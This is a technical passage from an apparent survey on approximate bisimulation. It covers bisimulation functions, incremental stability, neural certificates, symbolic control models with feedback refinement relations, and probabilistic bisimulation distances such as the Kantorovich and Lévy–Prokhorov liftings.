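Both are sums of squares. If the systems start together at 0.5, their outputs never differ by more than √(0.5⁴/8) ≈ 0.088. If they start at 0.1, the bound is about 0.0035, which is consistent with the linear approximation being best near zero.

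If the search fails, a bisimulation function may still exist, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and a q of higher degree might have worked. Raising the degree takes much more computation, though. For two systems with ten variables each, z has up to 231 monomials if q has degree 4 and 1,771 if it has degree 6.

Girard and colleagues also treat hybrid systems, which switch between modes that each have their own equations, like a heater that turns on and off. They use one simulation function and one error bound per mode. The new mode's bound must cover the largest error that a switch can produce when the error beforehand is within the old mode's bound. If no mode can recur, one can compute the bounds in order. If modes can recur, the error might grow with each cycle, so suitable bounds may not exist. They do exist if, for instance, no switch increases the simulation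 function.

### Incremental stability

The examples so far work because the systems forget their past errors. Control theorists call a system incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories under the same input converge towards each other. They need not converge to a fixed point, and may keep moving for as long as the input does. Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, use a version that also allows the inputs to differ. For trajectories x and x̂ with inputs u and û, it requires

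$$|x(k)-\hat x(k)|\ \le\ \beta\big(|x(0)-\hat x(0)|,\,k\big)+\gamma\Big(\sup_j|u(j)-\hat u(j)|\Big)$$

at every step k, where β tends to zero as k grows and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. For x′ = 0.5x + u, one can take β(r, k) = 0.5ᵏr and γ(s) = 2s.

To prove this property, one looks for a function V(x, x̂) that lies between two increasing functions of |x − x̂| and satisfies

$$V(x',\hat x')-V(x,\hat x)\ \le\ -\alpha_3(|x-\hat x|)+\sigma(|u-\hat u|),$$

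where α₃ and σ are also increasing and zero at zero. Under equal inputs the last term vanishes, so V cannot increase. Once rescaled to bound the output gap, V is a bisimulation function between the system and a copy of itself that starts elsewhere.

An engineer usually wants to compare the system with an imperfect copy. Suppose each step multiplies the gap |x − y| by at most ρ < 1 and the copy's error adds at most e. Then max{|x − y|, e/(1 − ρ)} is a bisimulation function, by the argument that gave 0.2 = 0.1/(1 − 0.5) above. The precision e/(1 − ρ) gets much looser as ρ approaches 1. With ρ = 0.99, the same error of 0.1 per step gives a precision of 10 instead of 0.2.

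The formula gives no bound when ρ ≥ 1. Girard and Pappas require unstable linear parts to match exactly, and they enforce this by setting V to infinity wherever those parts differ.

Chaotic systems fail in another way, because their trajectories may stay bounded while small gaps between them grow. An example is a point on a circle of circumference 1 whose position doubles at each step, with whole turns dropped. Two points 10⁻⁶ apart are about 0.26 apart after 18 steps. Any gap below 0.25 keeps doubling until it reaches at least 0.25, so every valid V must be at least 0.25 at every pair of different points. The constant function V = 0.5 meets both conditions, but only because no two points on this circle are more than 0.5 apart. For some unstable plants, engineers can add a controller that makes the plant incrementally stable, then build the simpler model from the controlled plant. Basu and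 colleagues list several methods for designing such controllers.

### Verifying a 100-dimensional system with ten variables

In a 2007 experiment, Girard and Pappas tested how much computation a bisimulation function can save on a linear system with 100 variables and no disturbances. They chose the dynamics of 94 dimensions at random, and the other six were unstable. The task was to prove that no trajectory enters an unsafe disc in the output plane. Computing the reachable set of the full system took 51 seconds on a 700 MHz Pentium III.

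They first kept only the six unstable dimensions. A quadratic bisimulation function bounded the distance between this smaller system and the full one, and they enlarged the disc by that bound. If the smaller system's reachable set misses the enlarged disc, the full system is safe. The computation took less than a second, but the reachable set touched the enlarged disc, so the test was inconclusive even though the full system was safe.

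They then added the four stable directions that decay most slowly. The ten-variable model had a smaller error bound, its reachable set did not intersect the enlarged disc, and the proof succeeded in about 4 seconds. Including the failed attempt, the work took about a tenth of the time needed for the full system.

An earlier experiment with disturbances gave a similar result. A six-variable model was enough to prove that a system with ten variables and ten inputs was safe, but a four-variable model was too coarse. Girard and Pappas conclude that robustness makes verification easier, since a system that stays far from the unsafe set can be verified with a larger error and hence a smaller model. But two examples are too few to show how large the reduction in model size usually is. A system with many slowly decaying directions would need a larger model than one with only a few.

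### Learning the function from samples

The methods above need equations. An engineer who has only a simulator can train a neural network to act as V, penalising it wherever it violates a condition at a sampled pair of states. The engineer must then show that the conditions also hold between the samples, which is difficult.

The usual check relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between its arguments. Suppose every point lies within distance r of some sample, a condition holds at each sample with margin m, and the amount of violation has Lipschitz constant L. If Lr ≤ m, the condition holds everywhere.

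Basu and colleagues apply this check to a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, trained to prove incremental stability. For an electric motor with two variables, they report r = 0.004, L ≈ 1.5 and m = 0.01, so the violation can grow by at most 0.006 between samples. Training took about 15 minutes. A system with one variable took 10 minutes and needed much denser samples, with r = 0.000177.

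The check is only as reliable as its Lipschitz constants, which are estimated from samples. In the one-variable example, the next state is x + 0.01(−√x + u) for x between 0 and 0.5. The system's Lipschitz constant in x is estimated as 1, but no such constant exists on that interval because the slope of √x grows without limit near zero.

In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) train two networks to transfer a controller from one system to another. One network gives each pair of states a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 means the pair is related. The other is the interface function, which converts a control action chosen on the first system into an action on the second. They chose a score because the classical simulation function caused numerical instability. Training took 20 minutes for a vehicle benchmark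 with an output tolerance of 0.02 and 50 million sampled pairs, and 12 hours for a double pendulum with a tolerance of 0.05 and 1.5 million pairs.

In follow-up work with random disturbances, Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025), in *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, report four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Variables in the model | Variables in the plant | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
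| Vehicle, simple | 1 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| Vehicle, detailed | 3 | 5 | 120 minutes |
| Pendulum, from one joint to two | 2 | 4 | 150 minutes |
| Marine vessel | 3 | 6 | no formal guarantee |

They concede that the vessel would need too many samples for a guarantee. The pendulum seems to have the same problem. A pair of its states has six coordinates, each with a range of length 1, and the stated sample spacing is 0.001. A full grid would therefore contain 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ pairs, far more than one graphics card can evaluate in 150 minutes.

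The required margin causes a further problem in all three papers. Basu and colleagues require V to lie above one bound and below another by a margin. For two identical states both bounds are zero, so in the motor example V would have to be at least 0.01 and at most −0.01. In the 2024 vehicle benchmark, related samples must score at least 0.8 and gain another 0.3 at the next step, although the maximum score is 1. The 2025 conditions require the average of V to fall by a fixed amount at every step, which is impossible to sustain because V is never negative. The conditions as printed therefore cannot all hold, so they do not establish the formal guarantees. The simulations still provide some evidence of closeness. For the first three 2025 benchmarks, the outputs differed by more than the chosen tolerance in 3, 52 and 867 of 10,000 runs each.

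A weaker requirement would be enough and would leave a margin: all pairs with V ≤ c must move to pairs where V is slightly below c. In the example with factor 0.5, pairs with a gap of at most 0.25 move to pairs with a gap of at most 0.225. A sampling check could use the difference of 0.025 as its margin, but the precision would then be 0.25 instead of 0.2.

Another way around the problem is to learn the error of a single step. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a network to bound the difference between the next states of a mathematical model and a simulator. It then adds the Lipschitz allowance to the learned bound, so no condition has to hold with a margin. This gives the one-step error e, but bounding the gap over all time still requires a contraction factor ρ below 1.

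Grids are also common outside neural methods. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), data-driven methods for simulation relations typically need measurements of the full state, and most divide the state space into cells. Some recent work returns to semidefinite programming and uses recorded data in place of the unknown equations. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) does this for linear systems with unknown matrices. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) does it for nonlinear systems, and the same conditions also yield the interface function.

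If the equations are known, a solver can replace the sampling check. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) finds exact bisimulations by alternating between a learner and a solver. The learner proposes parameters for a candidate relation, and the solver searches all states for a violation and returns any it finds to the learner as a new example. When the solver proves that no violation exists, the relation is correct at every state, and the proof doesn't need a grid or a Lipschitz constant.

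## Finite models of continuous systems and the controllers built on them

Many algorithms can design a controller for a finite system because they can examine every state. A plant with real-valued variables has infinitely many states, so engineers replace it with a symbolic model, a finite transition system that approximates the plant to a known precision. They compute a controller for the model and then translate it into a controller for the plant, a step known as refinement. Approximate bisimulation guarantees that this step is sound.

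### Sampling, rounding and drawing the transitions

Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, give a construction for plants whose only input is a choice among a few modes, such as the positions of an electrical switch. In general, the construction has four steps:

1. Choose a sampling time τ. The controller may change the input only at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on.
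2. Lay a grid over the region of interest. The grid points are the states of the model. Write η for the rounding error, the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest grid point.
3. Keep a finite set of inputs. A switched plant already has one.
4. For each grid point q and each input, simulate the plant from q for time τ and round the endpoint to a nearest grid point q′. Add a transition from q to q′ with that input as its label.

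Suppose the plant is incrementally stable with rate λ, so that under equal inputs a gap r shrinks to at most e^(−λτ)r in one sampling period. Relate a plant state x to a grid point q if they are at most ε apart. When both systems apply the same input, the plant moves to some x′, and the simulation from q ends at a point at most e^(−λτ)ε from x′. Rounding moves this point by at most η. The new pair is therefore still within ε if

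$$e^{-\lambda\tau}\varepsilon+\eta\le\varepsilon .$$

This is the earlier bound e/(1 − ρ) with the rounding error as e and e^(−λτ) as ρ.

With λ = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the condition allows η up to about 0.039. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, each grid point covers a cell about 0.079 wide. A square of side 2 then needs 26 cells per axis, or 676 in all. A six-dimensional cube of the same side needs 26⁶, about 309 million. Girard and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which requires a spacing of 2η/√n in n dimensions. With the same λ, this spacing would raise the counts to 1,296 and about 63 billion.

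A shorter sampling time also makes the model larger, because each rounding error has less time to decay before the next sample. With τ = 0.05, the square needs 206 cells per axis instead of 26. A longer sampling time allows a coarser grid, but the controller reacts less often. The relation covers only the sampling instants, so an engineer needs a separate argument for what happens between them.

If the input can take a continuous range of values, keeping only some of them adds another error μ, and the condition becomes e^(−λτ)ε + μ + η ≤ ε. In the example, μ = 0.01 raises the count for the square from 676 to 1,225. Numerical error in the simulations enters the condition in the same way.

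### A controller for a voltage converter

Suppose the task is to keep the plant inside a safe set. On the finite model, an algorithm starts with all grid points in the set and repeatedly deletes every point from which no input leads to a remaining point, until no more can be deleted. The most permissive controller allows every input that keeps the model among the remaining points.

Girard and colleagues tried this on a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by opening and closing a switch. The model's state, a current and a voltage scaled by five, had to stay in a rectangle 0.4 wide and 0.1 high. The circuit is incrementally stable in both modes, but only weakly. With τ = 0.5, each step removes about 0.7% of the gap between two trajectories, so the rounding error had to be 145 times smaller than the desired precision.

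They first used a grid with spacing 0.025, which gave ε = 2.6. This is far larger than the rectangle, so the guarantee was useless. A grid 100 times finer gave ε = 0.026 and had 642,001 states. Building this model and computing the controller took less than 60 seconds in total. The refined controller keeps the real circuit within 0.026 of the rectangle in each coordinate. (An engineer who needs the circuit to stay inside the rectangle itself would shrink the rectangle by ε before computing the controller.)

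The second plant becomes unstable if it switches modes too quickly, although each mode is stable on its own. The controller must therefore wait at least two time units between switches. The model records the current mode and the time since the last switch, which brings it to 7,696,008 states. The computation took about 130 seconds and gave a precision of 0.34.

### Why the disturbance must move after the controller

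The converter model has no disturbances. When wind or a varying load also acts on the plant, an ordinary approximate bisimulation is no longer enough. Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, show this with the equation ẋ = −2x + 2uv. The controller chooses u between 1 and 2, and the disturbance v lies between 0.4 and 1. (The paper prints uv, but its numerical results fit 2uv.)

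For states between 0 and 2 and τ = 1, a model with only three states, whose outputs are 0, 1 and 2, is approximately bisimilar to the plant with precision 0.6. The controller must get from 0 to model state 1 or 2 in one step, which for the plant means reaching at least 0.4. The model has a transition from 0 to 1, which the plant can match with u = 1 and v = 1, reaching 0.865. But the controller doesn't choose v, and if v is 0.4, the plant with u = 1 reaches only 0.346 and misses the goal. Choosing u = 2 would have worked, because the plant then reaches at least 0.692 for every v. Ordinary approximate bisimulation cannot distinguish u = 1 from u = 2 here, because it treats u and v as one move by one player.

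Pola and Tabuada therefore use an alternating relation, which combines approximate bisimulation with earlier work by Rajeev Alur and colleagues. Each round of the matching game now has four moves:

1. The challenger chooses a control action in one system.
2. The responder chooses a control action in the other system.
3. The challenger chooses a disturbance in that other system.
4. The responder chooses a disturbance in the first system.

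The resulting states must again be related. The three-state model fails this test because it has a transition from 0 to 2, but if v = 0.4, no control action takes the plant from 0 beyond 0.692.

If the relation does hold, it gives a way to refine the model's controller into one for the plant. Suppose the plant is in state x, the model is in a related state q, and the model's controller chooses an action at q. The second move of the game gives a matching action for the plant. The plant then moves under whatever disturbance occurs, and a sensor measures its new state x′. The fourth move gives a model disturbance that leads to some q′ related to x′, and the process repeats. The model's controller meets the specification under every model disturbance, so the resulting model run meets it, and the plant's output stays within ε of that run.

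Refinement requires only the half of the relation in which the challenger starts with the model. The other half guarantees that if some controller can keep the plant in a set S, then some controller can keep the model within ε of S. So if the algorithm proves that the model has no such controller, no controller can keep the plant in S.

Pola and Tabuada prove that any incrementally stable plant with closed and bounded input sets has a symbolic model of this kind for every precision ε. The model is finite if the state space is bounded. They also show that a plant without this stability may have no such model, even with countably many states. One example is ẋ = x on the real line. Because there are uncountably many real numbers, a countable model would have to relate two different ones to the same state. As the plant runs, these two points move apart exponentially, but they must always share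 a related model state. Once they are more than 2ε apart, no output can be within ε of both.

### Controllers that only need to know the cell

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, raise two objections to this kind of refinement. The refined controller needs the plant's exact state, but a real sensor may only determine which cell the state is in. The controller also contains a copy of the model, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

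They give a small example of each problem. In the first, two plant states share one model state. Input 1 takes the plant to the goal from one state but leaves it in place in the other, and input 0 does the reverse. The alternating relation holds because each plant state has a suitable input, but a controller that receives only the model state cannot determine which input to use. In the second example, one plant state is related to two model states, and the model's controller uses a different input in each. The right input depends on how the plant reached its current state, so the refined controller needs memory even though the original had none. Both examples also satisfy the definition of approximate bisimulation with precision 1, so allowing a numerical tolerance does not solve either problem.

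Their solution is a stricter relation, the feedback refinement relation. If the model's states are cells and each cell is related to the points inside it, the relation requires two things for every point x in a cell q:

- the plant accepts at x every input that the model accepts at q;
- for each such input, every cell that contains a possible next state of x is a successor of q in the model.

The controller can then find the current cell, look up the input and apply it directly to the plant. If the specification involves a sequence of tasks, the controller still has to remember which task is next, but it does not need a copy of the model. Reissig and colleagues prove that this works for every specification on trajectories. Conversely, they prove that if every controller for the model works on the plant in this way, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation.

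The construction does not require the plant to be stable. For each cell and input, one simulates the plant from the centre of the cell and draws a box around the endpoint, large enough to contain the endpoints from all other points of the cell. The model gets a transition to every cell the box touches. For ẋ = x + u, τ = 0.5 and cells of width 0.1, the box is about 0.165 wide and usually touches two or three cells. The controller must work whichever of these cells the plant reaches. With a stable plant the box would be narrower than the cell, but it could still touch two cells.

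Their main example is a vehicle that must patrol forever between two places in a maze without hitting a wall. Two such vehicles with slightly different headings drift apart under the same steering, so the plant is not incrementally stable. The finite model uses a grid of 51 × 51 positions and 35 headings, with 49 inputs, and has 37,266,181 transitions. Building it took 2.25 seconds and computing the controller took 0.54 seconds. An earlier method took 13,509 and 535 seconds for these steps on a similar problem with a simpler specification, though on an older processor.

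Whether a controller could be found depended on the size of the boxes. Reissig and colleagues repeated the computation with one growth estimate for all inputs instead of a separate estimate for each. The number of transitions rose by only 16%, but no controller for the resulting model could do the task. The plant had not changed, so the failure was due entirely to extra transitions that the plant could never take. A failed search for a controller is therefore inconclusive, as it is with any one-sided relation.

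Another drawback is that the controller must apply the same constant input throughout a cell for a whole sampling period. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) shows that each of several known relations corresponds exactly to one way of connecting the model's controller to the plant, so an engineer can choose one to suit the available sensors and computing power. For ẋ = x + u, a controller that can measure x continuously could add the correction −2(x − q) to the model's input, where q is now the simulated trajectory. The gap would then shrink at rate 1, and the grid condition for stable plants would apply. A controller that knows only the cell cannot make this correction. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) covers an intermediate case in which the controller may use the exact state but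 has no memory of earlier ones.

Engineers also use these grids to make learned controllers safe. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) uses feedback refinement relations to compute shields, which block actions that could lead to a safety violation. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) computes a shield from a rectangular grid, then uses reinforcement learning to search for a near-optimal strategy among the actions the shield allows.

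### Two-sided guarantees without incremental stability

*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that some unstable plants have approximately bisimilar finite models. In its example, the plant's state doubles at every step and the plant runs only while the state is between 1 and 16. Dividing this range into sixteen cells gives a precision of 1. The cells are narrow near 1, where errors will still double several times, and wide near 16, where the plant is about to leave the range. If the range is instead unbounded from 1 upwards, no such model exists for any fixed ε.

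The tolerance can also depend on the state. If the required precision is 0.5 near 1 but only 3 near 13, eight cells are enough, while a uniform precision of 0.5 would need 32. With a tolerance that grows in proportion to the state, even the unbounded range has a model, though an infinite one. Coppola and colleagues prove that such models exist for a class of plants strictly larger than the incrementally stable ones. Their program finds the models by using a solver to search for violations and refining the cells until none remain. The resulting models were up to 50% smaller than grids based on Lyapunov functions. The method so far covers only deterministic plants without control inputs, so it helps with verification but not with controller design.

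For control, *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different property. A system is monotone if raising the state, the input or the disturbance never lowers the next state. Some models of road traffic are monotone, since more cars now never mean fewer cars later. If the task is to keep every queue below a limit, it is enough to check the largest state of a cell under the largest disturbances. The plant's output can therefore be far below the model's, but it must never exceed the model's by more than ε.

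Saoud and colleagues build two finite models of the plant. A controller for the first can be refined into one for the plant, and if the second has no controller, neither does the plant. If only the second has a controller, the plant may or may not have one, but a finer grid can narrow the gap between the models to any chosen bound. They report that incrementally stable systems were previously the only class for which anyone could construct models that can be used to show either that a controller exists or that none does. Their result covers only specifications that remain true when outputs get smaller or, in a mirrored version, larger.

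### Fewer states for the same precision

Uniform grids are still common because they are simple. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses ten cells per axis in a three-dimensional example, which gives 1,000 states.

One way to reduce the number of states is to let the controller choose how long to apply each input. In a stable plant, rounding error shrinks more during a long step, so long steps can use a coarse grid. The algorithm adds finer grid points only where the controller has to switch quickly. Girard compared the two approaches on the converter with a different safe rectangle and ε = 0.05. The uniform grid had 936,000 states and took 9.2 seconds, while the mixed grid had 6,000 and took 0.6 seconds. The controllers covered 93% and 92% of states, respectively.

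Longer steps can also help in models built from boxes, because each step rounds the result outwards to whole cells. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) illustrates this with an input held for two sampling periods. The possible endpoints touch 12 cells when computed in two steps, and three of those cells meet an obstacle. Computing them in one long step reduces this to four cells, all free of obstacles. The plant moves the same way in both cases, but the controller can use the input only with the one-step calculation.

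Girard's alternative to a grid is to use sequences of the last N inputs as the model's states. This works because the starting state of an incrementally stable plant matters less over time, so its recent inputs roughly determine its current state. For a traffic model with five variables and three modes, sequences of length 10 gave about 59,000 states and ε = 0.1, and length 12 gave 531,000 states and ε = 0.01. Making ε ten times smaller thus required nine times as many states, whereas a uniform grid in five dimensions would need about 100,000 times as many. The method suits plants with many variables and few modes. *Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) extends both grids and input sequences to plants with random noise and gives a test for which will produce the smaller model.

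### Finite models from measurements

The constructions so far require equations that a computer can simulate. If the equations are unknown, some methods first learn them from data and then build the finite model. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes several that use Gaussian process regression, which estimates the next state and its uncertainty. Other methods build the transitions directly from sampled moves. The survey also lists 2022 work by Abolfazl Lavaei and Emilio Frazzoli that obtains approximate alternating bisimulations from data.

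Many of these guarantees are probabilistic. A typical one is that, with high confidence over the choice of samples, the model omits at most a small fraction of the plant's possible moves. Such a guarantee is weaker than those above because a disturbance could repeatedly cause the moves that the model omits.

For monotone plants, each recorded sample gives a guaranteed bound on the next state for a whole region. For example, if a queue of 10 cars shrinks to 8 in one recorded step, any shorter queue will have at most 8 cars after a step with the same or smaller input and disturbance. Saoud and colleagues build both of their models from such data and give deterministic and probabilistic bounds on how much precision is lost compared with using the equations.

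With random noise, even a perfect model has many next cells, each with its own probability, and the data provide only estimates of them. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) builds finite models for this case. Some methods give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, so the controller has to work for every value in the range.

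## Tolerances on transition probabilities

When the uncertain numbers in a model are probabilities, the tolerance has to apply to random moves instead of outputs. The systems in this section are labelled Markov chains. Related states must have equal labels, but the probabilities of their next moves may differ by up to δ. Write P(s)(A) for the probability that the next state after s lies in the set A. (The first section used τ for this, but τ has since become the sampling time.)

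### Matching all but a fraction δ of each move

Josée Desharnais, François Laviolette and Mathieu Tracol introduced the standard relation in 2008. A reflexive and symmetric relation R between states with equal labels is a probabilistic approximate bisimulation with tolerance δ if, for every related pair (s, t) and every set A of states,

$$P(s)(A)\le P(t)(R(A))+\delta .$$

Here R(A) is the set of all states related to some member of A. Such a relation is called an ε-bisimulation in the literature. With δ = 0, it relates exactly the bisimilar states. For the fair coin and the coin with heads probability 0.501, taking A = {tails} gives 0.5 ≤ 0.499 + δ, so the least tolerance is 0.001.

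The condition covers every set because small differences can add up. Suppose a fair hundred-sided die gives each face probability 0.01, while a second die gives half the faces 0.011 and the rest 0.009. The probability of each face differs by only 0.001. But the fifty likelier faces have a total probability of 0.55 on the second die and 0.5 on the first, so the tolerance must be at least 0.05.

A state with 30 successors has about a billion sets of successors, too many to test one by one for every pair. Couplings avoid this. R has tolerance δ exactly when, for every related pair (s, t), some coupling of their next moves puts a weight of at least 1 − δ on related pairs. Spork and colleagues give a version of this result, and a network of pipes shows why it holds:

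- a pipe of capacity P(s)(s′) runs from a source to each successor s′ of s;
- a pipe of capacity P(t)(t′) runs from each successor t′ of t to a sink;
- a pipe of unlimited capacity runs from s′ to t′ whenever they are related.

The largest possible flow from source to sink is the largest weight that a coupling can put on related pairs. By a classical theorem, it equals the least total capacity that one must remove to separate source from sink. Let A be the successors of s whose supply pipes stay. One must then remove the other supply pipes, with capacity 1 − P(s)(A), and the outlets of all states related to A, with capacity P(t)(R(A)). So the flow reaches 1 − δ exactly when

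$$1-P(s)(A)+P(t)(R(A))\ \ge\ 1-\delta\quad\text{for every } A,$$

and this is the original condition rearranged.

Probability tolerances add along a chain of related states, as output tolerances do. The union of all relations with tolerance δ also has tolerance δ, so there is always a largest such relation.

### The bisimilarity distance and a state that leaves its loop

The bisimilarity distance d also uses couplings, but it measures mismatches over the whole run. Fatmi and colleagues define it as the least function that satisfies

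$$d(s,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the labels of } s \text{ and } t \text{ differ},\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_{\omega}\ \sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,d(u,v) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where ω ranges over the couplings of the next moves of s and t. The word "least" matters. If two states have the same label and each loops for ever, the equation reduces to d(s, t) = d(s, t), which every number solves. The states are bisimilar, so the right solution is 0.

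This agrees with the first section's description of d as the least probability of a mismatch. Choosing a coupling for every pair of states in advance produces a single Markov chain on pairs. The distance d(s, t) is the least probability, over all such choices, that the chain started at (s, t) reaches a pair of states with different labels.

An example separates d from the tolerance. State s loops for ever. State t has the same label and loops with probability 1 − δ, but otherwise moves to a state u with a different label. Since s has only one successor, there is only one coupling, with weight 1 − δ on (s, t) and δ on (s, u). The states s and t are therefore related with tolerance δ. But their distance x = d(s, t) must satisfy

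$$x=(1-\delta)\,x+\delta ,$$

so x = 1 for every δ above 0. Even if δ is one in a billion, t will eventually move to u with probability 1.

Desharnais makes the same point with a communication channel that loses each message with probability δ. Compared with a perfect channel, it has tolerance δ and distance 1. Desharnais considers the small value an advantage, because an imperfect implementation should be close to its specification. That is reasonable when the channel carries only a few messages, but the distance d is the better measure when no message may be lost, however long the channel runs.

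A discount, which is standard in reinforcement learning, is a compromise between the two. Multiplying the sum in the definition of d by 0.9 changes the equation for δ = 0.01 to x = 0.9(0.99x + 0.01), which gives x ≈ 0.083. This is the probability of a mismatch if the run also stops with probability 0.1 before each step. The choice of factor matters a great deal, since 0.99 would give x ≈ 0.50.

If both states can leave their loops, with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02, the best coupling keeps them together with probability 0.98 and lets them leave together with probability 0.01. Then x = 0.98x + 0.01, so d = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for 0.0001 and 0.0002, because only the ratio matters. (Desharnais gives the difference between the two loss probabilities as the distance between two imperfect channels, which would be 0.01 here. That is too small, because the probabilities of 69 successful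 transmissions in a row are about 0.50 and 0.25.)

The distance can also be smaller than the tolerance. Suppose two states each move with probability 0.1 to a coin flip, and otherwise to the same state, whose label differs from the coins'. One coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, so the runs differ with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With any tolerance below 0.1, however, the coins are unrelated, and the 0.1 probability of moving to each coin has no match. The two original states therefore also need a tolerance of 0.1.

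| Pair of states | Least tolerance | d | d with discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with heads probability 0.5 and 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Loops for ever; leaves with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.083 |
| Leaves with probability 0.01; with 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.076 |
| Coins with 0.5 and 0.6, rarely reached | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |

The simulated die from the first section lies between these cases. Its biased coin needs a tolerance of 0.01, and a roll takes about 3.7 flips on average, so d is about 0.036.

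### Kantorovich and Lévy–Prokhorov liftings

A lifting is a rule that turns a distance between states into a distance between distributions over states. Given a lifting, one can look for a behavioural distance in which the distance between any two states with equal labels equals the lifted distance between their transition distributions. Both d and the least tolerance are distances of this kind, obtained from different liftings.

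The lifting of d is the Kantorovich distance, the least average distance between the two outcomes over all couplings. Deng and Du (2018), in *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation*, trace it to Gaspard Monge's 1781 problem of how best to shovel a pile of sand into a hole of the same volume. In the 1940s, Leonid Kantorovich gave a more flexible formulation that computers can solve in polynomial time.

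For the least tolerance, Desharnais proved in 2025 that the lifting is the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. Between distributions μ and ν it is the smallest r such that, for every set A,

$$\mu(A)\le \nu(A_r)+r\quad\text{and}\quad \nu(A)\le \mu(A_r)+r,$$

where A_r contains all points within r of A. (If no smallest r exists, one takes the infimum.) In terms of couplings, at most a weight of r may fall on pairs that are more than r apart. The same number thus limits both how far apart matched successors may be and how much probability may go unmatched. Desharnais worked out this formula from the relation and only afterwards discovered that probability theorists already had it.

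The looping example shows the difference. With δ = 0.01, the coupling puts weight 0.99 on a pair at distance x and 0.01 on a pair at distance 1. The two liftings turn this into

$$x=0.99\,x+0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad x=\max\{x,\,0.01\}.$$

The least solution is 1 under the Kantorovich lifting, which adds the risk of each new step to the risk of later ones, and 0.01 under the Lévy–Prokhorov lifting, which keeps only the larger of the two.

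Logic offers another way to compare them. Suppose formulas have truth values between 0 and 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any formula's value between them. Wild (2025), in *Non-Expansive Quantitative Coalgebraic Logic*, contrasts two operators on the next state. "Probably φ" is the expected value of φ. "Generally φ" is the largest α such that φ has value at least α with probability at least α. If φ has value 1 or 0.2 with equal probability, "probably φ" is 0.6 and "generally φ" is 0.5. Formulas built with "probably" give d, while those built with "generally" give the least tolerance, provided every state has finitely many successors.

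The property that the label stays the same for n steps has value 1 under either operator at the state that loops for ever. At the state that leaves with probability 0.01, "probably" gives 0.99ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. "Generally" gives 0.99 for every n ≥ 1, because at each step the next state has a value of at least 0.99 with probability 0.99.

Like the Kantorovich distance, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance has one definition by couplings and another by functions on the states. *Case Studies in Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* (2025) proves that these two definitions agree. It also shows that the corresponding definitions disagree for the standard variant of the Kantorovich distance that averages the p-th power of the distance, with p > 1.

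### Why testing only closed sets is not enough

A set is closed under R if it contains every state related to any of its members. *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) presents a weaker relation, which requires only that P(s)(A) and P(t)(A) differ by at most δ for every closed set A. This is convenient for continuous state spaces, where the probability of R(A) may be undefined even when the probability of A is defined. Desharnais considers only discrete distributions for this reason.

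In one of Abate's examples, the next state of each of two processes is normally distributed around zero, with different spreads. If only the sign of the state matters, the processes are bisimilar, because each sign has probability 0.5 in both. If the mean of the noise in one process shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, one sign has probability of about 0.54 in that process, and the two processes are related with tolerance 0.04.

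That result is sensible, but others are not. Let δ = 0.1 and take eleven states u₀, …, u₁₀ with equal labels. From uᵢ the chain moves to a state labelled heads with probability i/10 and otherwise to one labelled tails. These probabilities differ by 0.1 between neighbouring states, so R may relate them. Let s always move to u₀ and t always to u₁₀. After two steps, the chain from s is certain to be in a state labelled tails, and the chain from t in one labelled heads.

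Yet s and t satisfy the weaker condition. A closed set that contains u₀ must also contain u₁, hence u₂, and so on up to u₁₀, so both s and t enter such a set with probability 1. With enough intermediate states, the same construction works for any δ above 0. Spork and colleagues adapt this example from later work by Bian and Abate. They also prove that, for δ below 1, the weaker relation guarantees close probabilities for the labels one step ahead, but not two steps ahead.

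Worse, neither s nor t can reach u₁ to u₉, so deleting these nine states would change whether s and t are related without changing what either can do. The relation of Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol does not have this problem. For A = {u₀}, the set R(A) is {u₀, u₁}, and t enters it with probability 0, so s and t are unrelated for every δ below 1.

### Relations that allow states to be merged

Merging states requires an equivalence relation, since each state must belong to exactly one class. For equivalence relations, the closed sets are the unions of classes, and the two conditions above agree. In the last example, an equivalence would have to relate u₀ to u₁₀ directly, but that pair does not satisfy the conditions.

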